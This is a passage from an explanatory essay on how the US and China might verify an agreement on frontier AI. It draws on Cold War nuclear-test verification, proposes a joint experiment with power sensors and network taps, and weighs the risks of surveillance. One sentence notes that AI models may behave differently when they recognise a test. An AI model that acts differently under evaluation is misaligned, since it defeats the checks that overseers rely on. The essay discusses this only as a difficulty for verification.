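According to Dong, the Chinese government believes that safety tests designed around American companies' closed models serve those companies' interests, and it suspects that terms such as "frontier threshold" help to justify export controls. The US government, Dong says, finds little comfort in a safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide together which abilities to test, what evidence to require, and how outsiders could check it without seeing the weights.

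Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, but that this is not yet practical for a frontier training run. Dong also accepts that arms control is only a partial guide, because AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. The checks would therefore have to be continuous, and politicians would still argue about where to set the limits.

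### Reasons to doubt that either side would agree

Neither government has announced that it would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel requires far less. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even talks are vulnerable to worries about access, verification and relative advantage. It notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

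Many Americans who favour preparing for an agreement also want to stay ahead of China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before the company endorsed the letter, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to keep their lead. The Institute for Progress recommends using talks with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and more spying on Chinese regulators and AI executives. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the proposed limits were meant to preserve the American lead and that the inspectors would be spies.

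Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because each side needs confidence only that the other is constrained. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a more modest course, in which the two countries share some information about emerging threats and how to test for dangerous abilities. This would not require inspections, but it would not show either side that the other was showing restraint.

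Negotiators might also settle for limits that are easy to check and leave out the ones that matter most. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws this warning from the nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed banning all tests, but Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered no more than three. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. A similar AI agreement might limit large, visible data centres but not secret military ones.

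### How rivals have tested equipment together

A later dispute about nuclear tests shows how joint work can help. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty, partly because they could not agree how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens shows how large the explosion was. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance.

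In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They decided to try their measurement methods side by side in what became the Joint Verification Experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The Americans set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets set off another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team measured both explosions with its own equipment. The Americans flew in 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of it, as photographs in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show.

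The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million, or roughly $70 million in today's money. In a statement after the second test, President Reagan said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty came into force in 1990 with a new protocol that let each side use the cable method at the other's larger tests. The protocol also let the host install devices that blocked any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion, so that the cables couldn't pick up details of the bomb.

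An AI version might work like this:

1. Each country sets up a rack of its own chips and runs public models on it, so that no secret weights are at risk.
2. The visiting team brings power sensors and network taps, with spare copies for the hosts to take apart.
3. The hosts run a mixture of declared inference and hidden training. They record what they ran and give the visitors a hash of the record.
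4. The visitors say what they think happened. The hosts then open the record, and both teams compare it with the visitors' answer.
5. The teams repeat the experiment in the other country.

This would also test the methods on Chinese chips. The studies of power sensors described earlier all used Nvidia chips, so nobody knows how well their results would apply to Huawei's.

By 1988, the Americans had already used CORRTEX in their own tests, and the two countries had agreed on the 150-kiloton limit in 1974. AI verification has neither mature equipment nor an agreed limit. Each team would also have a reason to keep its best disguises secret, so a successful experiment would show only that the equipment caught the disguises both sides were willing to reveal.

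A group of Chinese, American and British researchers has begun to discuss how such work could proceed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues say that governments first need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight (such as inspections), proof (such as zero-knowledge proofs) and infrastructure (such as network taps).

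They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing involving public authorities and industry.

A country will find it harder to accept tools that its rival developed alone. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre to find its weaknesses. The attacks would make the design stronger, but China would wonder whether the agencies had kept some weaknesses for themselves. Harack and colleagues recommend open projects and public rewards for finding flaws, which would let Chinese engineers look for the same weaknesses.

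### Terms that governments would have to settle

Even with perfect equipment, negotiators would have several choices to make, including when to check. If inspectors examine a training run only after it ends, a state could finish a forbidden model before anyone objects. Harack and colleagues point out that states may still prefer a delay, because any secrets that leak would be less valuable by then. The alternative, locking the chips until inspectors have approved the training plan, would let inspectors control when a rival's work could begin.

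The two sides would also have to choose a site for the jointly secured data centre, where the most sensitive checks would take place. China or the United States could seize a centre on its own territory if the agreement broke down. Putting the centre in a neutral country would reduce that risk, but both sides would have to send their models abroad.

For armed forces that refuse to disclose where their AI chips are, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers. Inspectors could examine these and fit them with monitors before the owner moved them to a secret location. It is not yet known whether the monitors could resist tampering there. Each state could take an easier step now by keeping new AI data centres away from secret weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that a future inspection would expose less.

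### How verification could become a means of control

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could do harm by exposing secrets, slowing innovation and concentrating information and power. For example, the network taps described earlier need a store of every request and answer, which a government could search to identify its critics. Letting the companies hold these records, and delete them soon after sampling, would reduce the danger but not remove it. Baker and colleagues also say that better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but governments could abuse them.

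Tools that can stop a chip from working are riskier than tools that only report. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. But if an agreement between two states required both to approve, a cheater could block its own punishment, and if either could act alone, each could shut down the other's industry. Giving other countries a vote could solve this, but a powerful state might not accept being outvoted.

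The Institute for Progress says that policies in this area should not create a regulatory system that is likely to be misused. One safeguard is to monitor only very large projects, as Baker and colleagues propose. Universities and most companies would then not be monitored. But this works only while dangerous AI needs large clusters. If developers learn to train powerful models across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they will, governments will have to choose between monitoring far more people and accepting a larger gap in the agreement.
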